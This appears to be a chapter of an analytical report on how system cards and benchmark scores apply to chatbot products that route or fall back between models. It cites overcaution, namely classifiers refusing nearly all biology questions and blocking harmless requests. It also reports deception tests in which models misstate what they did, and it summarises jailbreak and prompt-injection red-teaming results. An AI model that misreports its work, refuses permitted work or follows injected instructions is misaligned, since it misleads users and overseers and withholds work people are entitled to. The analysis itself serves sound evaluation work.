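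Fallbacks mainly affect people who work in the restricted fields. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Yet Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Both figures can be right if few sessions concern those subjects. A virologist who paid for Fable 5 would still have received Opus 4.8 for most of her work.

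Some early false alarms had nothing to do with what the user wrote. Hyrax describes a report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who found that "hello" set off the biology classifier in six sessions in a row. He suspected the cause was the names of the databases he had connected to Claude, one of which mentioned the global burden of disease. This is one user's diagnosis, but it fits Anthropic's explanation that the classifiers examine everything the model reads. The default setting would have switched his sessions from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 before he had asked a question.

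A false alarm can also cost money. At launch Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before any answer appeared. By September it charged for them in biology, distillation and frontier development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Customers also pay for the fallback answer, minus a credit for part of the cost of switching models. A biologist whose harmless request sets off the classifier may therefore pay for a refusal from one model and an answer from another.

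Switching by default is reasonable as long as the notice appears, because users can ignore the weaker answer or turn switching off. It is harder to defend for long, unattended tasks, where a notice may come too late to be useful. For users who got no notice, the early Codex arrangement was worse than either of Anthropic's options, because they couldn't prevent the switch or easily discover it.

Better classifiers can remove many false alarms but not all, because a vaccine developer and an attacker may need help with the same experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also try to verify who is asking. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program opens its most capable models to verified organisations, but not to biologists working alone. For cybersecurity, Anthropic offered approved organisations a version of Opus 5 with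 fewer restrictions, but had not yet done the same for Opus 5.5.

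## Which model does a safety claim about the product cover?

A safety test describes the model that the tester ran, but companies often attach the result to a product's name. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, accompanied a product with a router but gives separate results for each model. It has a lot of evidence about gpt-5-thinking but less about gpt-5-main, which answered most messages. It includes no test of the router, so readers can't work out from it how often ChatGPT as a whole gave unsafe answers.

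### What OpenAI tested

The card covers five models and one special setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro.

| Name in the card | Where people used it | Main tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT, API | Nearly everything, including deception, biology, cybersecurity and attacks by outside testers |
| gpt-5-main | ChatGPT | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, sycophancy, factual accuracy, health |
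| gpt-5-thinking-mini | ChatGPT after a usage limit, API | Basic safety tests (in the appendix), factual accuracy, health, cybersecurity, refusals in biology |
| gpt-5-main-mini | ChatGPT after a usage limit | Basic safety tests (in the appendix) |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | API | Basic safety tests (in the appendix), factual accuracy |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | ChatGPT | Biology; otherwise OpenAI relies on gpt-5-thinking's results |

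The basic tests cover requests for forbidden content, harmful requests that include a picture, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

OpenAI didn't rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". This is reasonable for questions such as whether the model refuses to help a burglar, since the weights are the same, but less so for questions about ability. At launch, OpenAI reported that outside experts preferred the pro version's answers to gpt-5-thinking's 67.8% of the time, and that it made 22% fewer major errors. OpenAI apparently recognised this limit, since it did test gpt-5-thinking-pro on biology, where more computation can raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to a danger threshold.

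The outside testing concentrated on gpt-5-thinking. More than 400 testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours looking for ways to misuse it. In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to use it and o3 to plan violent attacks, without knowing which model was which. They rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65% of the time. Concentrating on the most capable model makes sense for catastrophic risks, but the model that answers most messages matters more for everyday harms such as bad advice or abusive text.

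OpenAI describes the router in the card's introduction but gives no results for it. OpenAI also says it tested its system "end-to-end directly in the final product", but not whether those tests involved switching models. The closest thing to a published test of the product covers connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking them with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. The groups reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI updated its safeguards before the release. These attacks tested ChatGPT rather than a model alone, but they provide little evidence about routing.

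OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025 has the same gap. Each score is for a single model, and none is for GPT-5.1 Auto.

### How far the models differ

It matters which model OpenAI tested, because the models behaved very differently on jailbreaks. OpenAI added known jailbreaks to harmful requests and had a grading model check the answers. The card reports the results as not_unsafe scores, for example 0.995 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.934 for gpt-5-main on non-violent crime. The table shows these scores as failure rates.

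| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

On non-violent crime, the fast model failed about 13 times as often as the reasoning model. It also did slightly worse than GPT-4o in three of the four rows, a result OpenAI fairly described as close to parity. Someone who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and only got answers from the fast model therefore saw almost no improvement on this test.

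The gap between the fast and reasoning models can also close. In an adapted jailbreak test from November, the August version of the fast model failed 31.7% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 2.6%. On the same test, the newer fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, failed 2.4% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5.1 Thinking at 3.3%. OpenAI doesn't explain how this test differs from the one in the August card, so these figures shouldn't be compared with the August card's. For harmful requests with pictures, there was no real gap even in August, since both models failed less than 2.5% of the time in every category.

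Other results for gpt-5-main were mixed. In long, difficult conversations modelled on real ones, it handled requests for help with crime better than GPT-4o did, but it did worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI found both declines statistically significant. Its researchers read the sexual content and judged those violations to be of low severity. The model also got worse at putting OpenAI's instructions before the developer's, and the developer's before the user's. OpenAI promised to fix this.

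On deception, the card compares gpt-5-thinking only with o3. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned. It gave the models tasks they couldn't complete and checked whether they admitted it.

| Situation | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle that can't be removed | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
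| Question about a missing image | 9% | 87% |

OpenAI gives a partial reason for leaving out gpt-5-main. It looks for deception in real conversations by monitoring a model's written reasoning, which models that answer immediately don't produce. OpenAI adds that these models may have similar problems. This explains why there is no figure for gpt-5-main in live use, but the missing-image test should work on any model that accepts images. A grader can presumably tell from the answer whether the model described a photograph the user forgot to attach.

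A smaller model isn't always less dangerous. In simulated attacks on computer networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking. With hints, the mini model was the first to break into a simulated online shop. OpenAI thinks this is probably because gpt-5-thinking's runs are typically shorter. The results were still below the company's threshold for serious concern, but they show that a result for the larger model doesn't put an upper limit on the risk from the smaller one that replaces it when an allowance runs out.

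### What the "High" rating in biology covers

As a precaution, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could.

OpenAI has described the scope of the High rating in three ways. The card's introduction applies it to gpt-5-thinking, while a later section says OpenAI is treating "this launch" as High. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had treated "GPT-5" as High. A reader could take the rating to cover one model, everything released on 7 August, or every model with GPT-5 in its name.

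The safeguards show more clearly what the rating meant in practice. According to OpenAI, they covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including the pro setting, and to gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI doesn't list gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-nano as covered. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model assigns the answer to a risk category and determines whether the user may see it.

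Those three models still had some protection, because OpenAI trained every GPT-5 model to keep its answers within safe limits. The three may also have had checks that the card doesn't describe. OpenAI may have judged them too weak to reach the High level in biology, but it said only that the whole GPT-5 series fell short of High in cybersecurity.

The router's choice of model may determine which safety checks run. Suppose someone asks in simple words how to keep a virus stable outside the body. The router might send the question to gpt-5-main, where the biology checks may not apply. The product's safety would then depend on gpt-5-main knowing little that would help an attacker, and gpt-5-thinking's High rating provides no evidence of that.

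OpenAI also took part of its evidence from ChatGPT agent, a tool released earlier in 2025. The biology checks in both products used the same models, so OpenAI reported the earlier test results and did not test the checks again with GPT-5. In the earlier tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set.

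### From model scores to a failure rate for the product

The failure rate of a product with several models is a weighted average:

F = Σ s_m f_m

Here s_m is the share of prompts of the kind the claim is about that go to model m, f_m is model m's failure rate on those prompts, and Σ means adding up the products for all the models. For a claim about jailbreaks involving non-violent crime, s_m is model m's share of those jailbreaks, not of all prompts sent to ChatGPT.

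With the card's scores, an even split of the jailbreaks gives

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 6.6% = 3.55%

If only a tenth of them reach gpt-5-thinking, the result is

0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 6.6% = 5.99%

The second figure doesn't depend on how total traffic is split between the models. The reasoning model might answer half of all messages because people ask many hard questions about tax and programming. But if 900 of every 1,000 jailbreaks look easy and go to the fast model, the product still gives about 60 unsafe answers. OpenAI has published failure rates for its models, but not the share of jailbreaks that goes to each one. Altman's figures from August 2025 don't provide those shares, because they count people.

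Even so, if these two models answer all the prompts, the product's failure rate must lie between 0.5% and 6.6%, because it is a weighted average of their separate rates. The upper limit is the better guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can try to steer the router to the fast model by keeping the request short and not asking for careful thought. The average is more informative about accidental harm, because ordinary users don't choose their words with the router in mind.

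The value of f_m also depends on which prompts the router sends to the model. OpenAI ran each model directly on the test prompts, without a router. Suppose half the jailbreaks are crude and half are elaborate, and the fast model fails on 1% of the crude ones and 12.2% of the elaborate ones, which averages 6.6%. The reasoning model fails on 0.5% of both. If the router sends the elaborate half to the reasoning model and the crude half to the fast model, the product fails 0.75% of the time. If it does the reverse, the product fails 6.35% of the time. Each model receives half the prompts in both cases, so the card's averages would give 3.55% for either one.

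Safeguards outside the model also change the result. If r_m is the share of model m's unsafe answers that later checks stop, each model contributes s_m f_m (1 − r_m). The gpt-5-thinking system card gives an unsafe rate of 7.9% on difficult prompts written by biologists. The two biology checks together might stop 0.96 × 0.84, or about 80%, of those unsafe answers, which would reduce the rate to roughly 1.5%. This estimate is rough because the three figures come from different test sets and the checks may miss the same cases that the model gets wrong. Still, it shows that a model's score can make the product look worse than it is. A second model that failed only 3% of the time but had no checks after it would let more unsafe answers through.

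### Three kinds of claim

A public safety claim can name a particular model, describe the default model, or use only a name such as "GPT-5" or "ChatGPT". Each kind of claim needs different evidence, and OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 contains all three kinds.

Claims about a named model are the easiest to check because the reader knows which model to look up. OpenAI wrote that "GPT‑5 (with thinking) is less deceptive than o3 across the board". The system card supports this with tests in which gpt-5-thinking always did better than o3, but "across the board" is slightly too strong. When OpenAI divided the coding tasks by type of obstacle, gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive on 10 of 11. In real conversations, it was more deceptive than o3 in one category, leaving out sources that its instructions required, although in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

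Claims about the default model describe what people get if they change nothing. With a router, the default isn't a single model, but gpt-5-main comes closest. The launch post's claim that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error is a claim about the default, because it compares the old default with the new fast model. The matching figure in the system card is 44%, but it counts only responses with at least one *major* error, and the launch post omits the word "major". The error rate for individual statements, including minor errors, was 26% lower. OpenAI also tested gpt-5-main on a sample meant to represent all ChatGPT conversations, although in the product the router sent some of the harder ones to other models.

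A claim about the default model also goes out of date when the company changes the default. OpenAI's October addendum reports different scores for two dated versions of GPT-5, so a claim about "the default" needs a date as well.

Claims about "GPT-5" are the hardest to interpret, because the evidence may cover only the strongest model. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that o3 gave confident answers about missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with "just 9% for GPT‑5". The system card reports this result only for gpt-5-thinking. The post also gives GPT-5's score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, as 46.2%. That was gpt-5-thinking's score; the fast model, gpt-5-main, scored 25.5%, below o3's 31.6%. A subscriber who used to ask o3 about her medicines could have got worse answers after the launch if the router sent her questions to gpt-5-main. However, gpt-5-main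 did better than all earlier models on three narrower measures of health errors, including failing to warn people in urgent situations.

A claim about the whole product can still be sound if it holds for every model. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. Both main models were below 6% in the system card, so their combined rate is too, however the router divides messages between them. The comparison omits the two mini models, so it doesn't show that the claim holds for the whole product.

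The claim "GPT‑5 advances the frontier on safety" is too broad to test. Most of the results for gpt-5-thinking support it, but the jailbreak scores and the decline on hate speech for gpt-5-main count against it.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a paper comparing the models' abilities and limits, argues that OpenAI's presentation "deliberately makes the definition of model unclear". The launch post does mix up the models, but the charge of intent doesn't fit the system card, where OpenAI names each model, reports the two main ones side by side, admits where gpt-5-main got worse and explains when it relies on a proxy. All the corrections to the launch post above come from OpenAI's own figures. A company that wanted to hide the differences could have published one score for "GPT-5". However, OpenAI left out how the router divides harmful prompts among the models, so even a careful reader can only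 give a range for the product.

### Two system cards from 2026

By 2026 companies had put more safeguards around their models, so a safety claim could come from testing the model alone, the model with its safeguards, or the product as people use it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly reports results for the model alone in its main safety tests. OpenAI ran its difficult conversations and jailbreaks without the safeguards it uses in production, and warned that the jailbreak results measure "one layer of robustness". It also tested for deception without the standing instructions its own products include to prevent it. In other tests, OpenAI left protections on. It tested responses to teenagers with the protections for under-18s in place, and repeated some conversations about self-harm and violence with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several chats. Gray Swan, which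 tests AI systems by attacking them, ran its prompt injections against a version with safeguards. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

One test in the card shows how much a model's safety can depend on the instructions it is given. OpenAI gave four models office tasks in which they could do damage, such as making a payment without permission. It ran the tasks with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for approval, which is included by default for users. The table shows how often each model caused a harmful result.

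| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Model with the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's rate by more than half without changing the model's weights. Sol did slightly better than Luna without the policy but slightly worse with it. A company that tested the models only without the policy could therefore pick the wrong one as the safer model to switch to, although the gap here is small.

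Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses different names for the product and the model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to learn what the model could do without the extra safeguards, and Fable 5 to learn what the public would get. It notes which one it used for each test. Labeling the results correctly takes some care, and two days after publication Anthropic had to correct "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

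Anthropic's card also includes a safety claim about the whole product, counting the fallback model as part of the result. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, because the classifiers catch such requests and Opus 4.8 answers them. Anthropic also had outsiders attack the safeguards, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and researchers in a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find. It concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

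A safety claim about a product that reroutes requests depends on those requests still going to the same model. In June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 scored much like Opus 4.8 where its classifiers blocked requests. Since August, blocked biology requests have gone to Opus 5 instead, so the June statement no longer describes how the product handles them.

Some of the card's other results apply to only some users. Mythos 5 was in some ways worse than earlier models at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own website. Apps that use the model through the API have their own instructions, so their users may not benefit. Anthropic ran some of the biology tests on an earlier version that was trained to be helpful without the usual refusals and was never released to the public.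 It expected the final model to have similar dangerous abilities but didn't compare the two directly.

Anthropic's approach makes it easier to tell what a result covers, but its task was also easier because Fable 5 has one main model and, at launch, had one destination for blocked requests. It is also simpler to test whether a classifier blocks the right requests than whether a router correctly estimates their difficulty. Anthropic doesn't always test the public version either. For the next release, it ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, so users of Fable 5.1 have to assume that the results carry over. They probably do when no classifier blocks a request, because the two 5.1 models presumably share the same weights, as the first pair did.

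The title and most of the main text of OpenAI's card concern Astra, but ChatGPT subscribers who chose "GPT-6" in October got Sol at every level except Pro. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added on 22 September, is therefore more relevant to most of those subscribers than the headline results.

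## How can a product that switches models be tested as a whole?

To test a product that switches models, testers must send conversations through the real app, record which model writes each reply, and report results both overall and for each route. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 contain no such test. Outside researchers have begun to test chatbots through their apps, but they can rarely see which model answered. They know most about Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's software records its switches.

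### What tests of single models miss

Testers can calculate a product's failure rate from the failure rates of its individual models only if they know which conversations reach which model. For example, a test of the model that the router switches to leaves out users whose messages should have been sent there but weren't.

When the router switches models, the new model continues a conversation that another model partly wrote. Suppose GPT-4o has spent ten replies praising a man's plan to give up sleep, and another model advises against it in the eleventh. If his next message looks harmless and goes back to GPT-4o, that model may keep to the new advice or return to the praise. ChatGPT's safety routing decided separately for each message, so with two models, a 20-turn conversation could follow any of 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of models. Nobody can write a test for each sequence, so the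 tester has to let the router choose the model for each message.

Results also depend on the user's plan, the date and the software around the model. In *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, the biology software company LatchBio reports running the same tasks in two harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tasks and tools. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on most of the company's benchmarks, so testers can't use the same correction for the harness with every model.

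### What missed cases cost

Suppose a router moves conversations about delusions from a model that fails on 72.7% of the hard ones to a model that fails on 7.4%. These illustrative rates come from OpenAI's tests of the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT didn't switch between those versions; the second replaced the first.

If the router detects 80% of the hard conversations, the product fails on

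0.80 × 7.4% + 0.20 × 72.7% = 5.92% + 14.54% = 20.46%

A reader who saw only the destination model's score would expect 7.4%. The router misses a fifth of conversations, and these account for about 71% of the failures.

| Hard conversations detected | Destination model fails on | Product fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.4% | 20.5% |
| 80% | 0% | 14.5% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| 95% | 0% | 3.6% |

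Raising detection to 95% therefore helps more than making the destination model perfect, but a more sensitive detector would probably also switch more people who are fine.

The example assumes that the origin model fails equally often on the conversations the router misses and those it catches. That may be wrong, because the missed ones are probably calmer. The product's failure rate would be 15.9% if the origin model failed on only half of the missed conversations, and 23.9% if it failed on 90% of them. Testing the origin model alone can't settle this, because the tester doesn't know which conversations the router would have missed.

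A claim of "80% detected" is also ambiguous when the router decides message by message. Suppose a conversation contains five messages that show danger, and the router has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. It will almost certainly catch at least one, but will catch all five only about a third of the time. A company could truthfully report either probability as its detection rate.

### What a full test would include

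1. The tester sends prompts through the real app, with the menu choices, memory and standing instructions that users have. Because plans come with different models, the test needs at least a free account and an ordinary paid one.

2. For every reply, the tester records the time, the plan, the model the user chose, the model that answered and the reason for any switch. A company can take all this from its own servers. Outsiders depend on what the app shows, or on statistical methods that guess the model from its answers.

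3. Some conversations change direction. A danger sign might appear in the tenth message, give way to a question about train times, and return in the fifteenth. The tester grades the replies after the switch back as well as those during the switch.

4. Other conversations should not cause a switch at all, such as a widow's holiday plans or a student's question about vaccines. Without them, a router that switched everybody would look perfect.

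5. The report gives results by route and overall. In the example above, with 1,000 hard conversations, about 59 of the 800 that switched would fail, and about 145 of the 200 that didn't. The overall rate is what matters to users, while the split tells the company to work on the router first.

6. The tester repeats the same conversations whenever the company changes the router, a classifier or a destination model. GPT-5's router needed repeat tests on a regular schedule too, because OpenAI trained it continuously.

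OpenAI has already measured sycophancy in individual models on real traffic. Its GPT-5 system card reports an early trial in which gpt-5-main gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. If OpenAI drew the same kind of sample from all replies, whichever model wrote them, it could measure how often the product as a whole is sycophantic.

Sampling messages works for common faults such as flattery, but not for rare emergencies. At OpenAI's estimated rate for signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten with such signs. To test how the product handles emergencies, the company has to write conversations and send them through the router.

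### Why outsiders usually test the API

Researchers test models through the API because it is cheap, fast and easy to automate, but API calls bypass ChatGPT's router. *Beyond Simulations*, an article on the safety of AI for mental health, repeats a jailbreak test that an earlier paper had run in ChatGPT, but calls GPT-4o through the API "for consistency". That is sensible for comparing one model with another, but the results no longer cover the routing and filters that a ChatGPT user would have encountered.

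Testing an app takes much more work. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages by hand between the simulated user and ChatGPT for their study of delusional conversations. The assistants did this for 28 of the 56 conversations, a total of 560 turns.

Researchers can automate a browser instead, but companies limit how much one account can send. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) cut six standard benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858. With three further tests and five repetitions, they still had about 7,300 questions to send to each chatbot. They kept to 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At 150 questions every three hours, one account running continuously would need six days per chatbot.

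Wang and colleagues also warn that a platform's terms of service may restrict browser automation, even for research. They have released their tool with advice to respect those terms. Testing whether a router detects people in crisis poses a further problem, because it requires sending hundreds of alarming messages from accounts that the company may then flag.

### What studies of the apps found

Wang and colleagues compared the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps with the closest matching API models between March and May 2026. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, opened a new chat every time, and turned off memory. On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher. Two attempts at the same question also agreed more often through the API (96.9%) than through the app (94.8%).

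Some gaps were much larger than the average. In one test of sycophancy, the model reads two versions of a personal dispute with the blame reversed, and fails if it takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API. Some rankings also changed, so relying on API scores can lead someone to choose the lower-scoring model for the app. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

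The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding standing instructions that had circulated publicly made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. Changing the reasoning effort or the randomness of the answers didn't remove the gap either. The cause remains unclear, partly because the companies don't confirm that the app and the API run exactly the same model.

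In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each through the app and 100 times through the API. Clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. The app was usually more cautious than the API.

| Questions | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app |
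|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The bottom row is the most useful for judging safety, because the overall figures mix good answers with bad ones. A direct answer to a low-risk question, such as the number of a crisis line, may be just what the person needs. Gemini was an exception to the general pattern and gave slightly more direct answers in the app. The researchers used an automated browser for the app half of the study and checked 330 of the responses by hand, with almost identical results.

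The differences between a chatbot and its API can go in either direction, even within one company's products. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Instant behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, while GPT-4o behaved better in ChatGPT. They used the API versions that OpenAI's documentation recommends for studying ChatGPT's behaviour, so these were reasonable substitutes.

For shopping advice, the app and the API often drew on entirely different websites. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that 60.9% of the paired answers from ChatGPT and 43.4% of those from Gemini shared no websites. The form of a reply can also differ. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, every GPT-5.4 reply in ChatGPT began with a short note about how the model would approach the question, while the API replies had no such note.

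These studies show that API results are a poor substitute for testing the app, but they provide little evidence about routing. Wang and colleagues selected a model by name and started a new chat for each question, so the model could not switch mid-conversation. They treated routing as a source of error and tried to hold it constant by using the same network and subscription plan. Kirgis and colleagues used long conversations, but none of the three larger studies breaks down its app results by the model that answered, so they can't show whether a switch made a reply safer.

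### How testers scored Claude Fable 5

Testers of Fable 5 could count the switches, but they had to decide which model's score should include a fallback answer. They chose different methods, so their June 2026 results measure different things.

| Test and method | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, fallback answers counted | 64.9 | How good are the answers when fallback is on? |
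| Vals Index, fallback answers counted | 75.1% | The same question, on other tasks |
| Vals Index, refusals counted as failures | 74.9% | What does a developer get without fallback? |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks without a switch | 22.8% | How well does Fable 5 do on tasks it finishes alone? |
| Agents' Last Exam, all tasks | 22.0% | How well does Claude Code do with Fable 5 selected? |

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, published only the blended score. The product fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. The fallback rate was only 2% on the company's office-style work tasks, so it depends heavily on the type of task.

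A blended score is the right measure for a customer who will use the product with fallback on. It is a poor measure of the origin model, Fable 5, because it could rise when Anthropic improves only the fallback model.

The testers turned fallback on for Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), also because of frequent refusals. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index by only about 0.2 points, despite the steep drop on science questions.

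Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers the next version, gives enough detail to calculate a third score, for the tasks that Fable 5.1 completed without help. The table gives this score for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SRE Bench, which is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Tasks with fallback counted as failures | Only tasks without fallback |
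|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

A single run on SRE Bench can be reported as 11%, 23% or 42%. Another model took over at some point in 195 of the 262 tasks, and the 42% covers only the other 67. Those tasks may have been easier, so 42% is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would do on the full set without its safeguards. For an engineer who has to keep a website running, the relevant figure is 23% if her software uses fallback and 11% if it doesn't.

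Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long jobs, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 industry experts from projects the experts had already completed. Software checks the finished files. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, safeguards interrupted Fable 5 on about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks without a switch and 17.6% on tasks with one.

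The untouched tasks are a selected group with fewer science questions, so a fair comparison uses other models' results on the same tasks. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. GPT-5.5's lead over Fable 5 was 1 point on these tasks and 2 points on all tasks, which suggests that the switches lowered Fable 5's pass rate slightly. The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%, but the published rate is 22.0%. The testers may have counted interrupted and diverted tasks differently.

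All of these scores depend on which classifiers were running during the test. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, tested the original release in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and the second in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The software engineering score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the new classifier, which sent more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8.

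Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involved finding faults in a running system, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks that involved building and connecting systems, it fell by only 2 points. On Mercor's other benchmark, which covers professional services, Fable 5 solved 246 of 480 tasks before the change and 243 after it. A tester who repeated only that benchmark would have concluded that the new classifier made the product almost no worse for users.

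## Can users find out which model answered them?

After a fallback, Claude labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. ChatGPT users can look up which model their plan and menu choice normally give them, but confirming which model wrote a particular reply is harder. Statistical tests can distinguish two models using a few hundred answers, but they can rarely identify the model that wrote a single answer.

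A user may want to know the model family (such as GPT-6), the exact model (such as GPT-6 Sol), or why the chatbot switched models. The family name is the easiest to find, but it is often the least useful because it can cover several models. GPT-6 covered three in OpenAI's release notes of 7 October 2026.

### Labels and notices

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, ChatGPT began in August 2025 to show which model had generated an answer when the user hovered over the "Regenerate" button. This label is better evidence than the menu, which shows only what the user selected. But users have to check each reply separately, and they can't hover over a button on a phone.

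It is unclear whether ChatGPT still shows this label. OpenAI's help page on GPT-5.5 explains how to retry an answer with the icon beneath it but doesn't mention a model name there. The menu also became less specific in March 2026, when OpenAI reduced the main choices to Instant, Thinking and Pro.

In *The model picker disappeared*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber complained that the Android app no longer showed the current model at the top of the conversation. A support reply suggested typing "/model" to see whether the selection options appeared. Those options would let the subscriber choose a model for the next message but wouldn't show which model wrote the last reply.

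The "thinking trace" that ChatGPT can display while a model reasons is also an unreliable sign of which model answered. With GPT-5.5, users who selected Thinking themselves always saw a trace, but OpenAI said it might not appear if the router moved a message from Instant to Thinking and the reasoning was brief. A reply without a trace could therefore have come from either model. A trace doesn't prove that the model changed either, because GPT-6 Sol now gives both quick and slow answers.

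Anthropic gives users more information. According to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users see a notice when the model has switched, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that answered. This applies on the web, in the phone app, in Claude Code and in Anthropic's other apps. However, users can't tell from a model's name whether the company has changed how the model behaves. In Fable 5's first two days, the hidden safeguard on AI development could weaken an answer that was still labeled Fable 5.

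### Asking the chatbot

In the September 2025 statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley told users that they could simply ask ChatGPT which model was active.

A model can't look up its name in its weights, but it can learn one from its training examples or read one in the product's standing instructions. A name learned in training may be out of date if the company later sells the model under another name. After a switch between models, the instructions may still contain the original model's name, and the new model may give that name as its own. Turley didn't explain how ChatGPT would determine which model was answering.

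Willison (2024) published what appeared to be the standing instructions of an unnamed model that the public could try. The instructions described it as ChatGPT, "based on the GPT-4 architecture", but he warned that such instructions "aren't guaranteed to contain truthful information". About a week later, technical details leaked in an error message confirmed that the model belonged to OpenAI. A contributor to the forum thread *What models are my custom GPTs using?* likewise advised people not to ask the model itself. Anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT could instruct it to say that it runs on Claude.

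A model instructed to claim another identity usually does so. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models who they were, 500 times each. The answers gave only the family and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, and fewer than 5% were right on details such as the model's size. The researchers then instructed three models from other companies to be Meta's LLaMA. Most answers followed the instruction, but a few contradicted it, including one in which the model said it came from "Mistral AI, not Meta AI".

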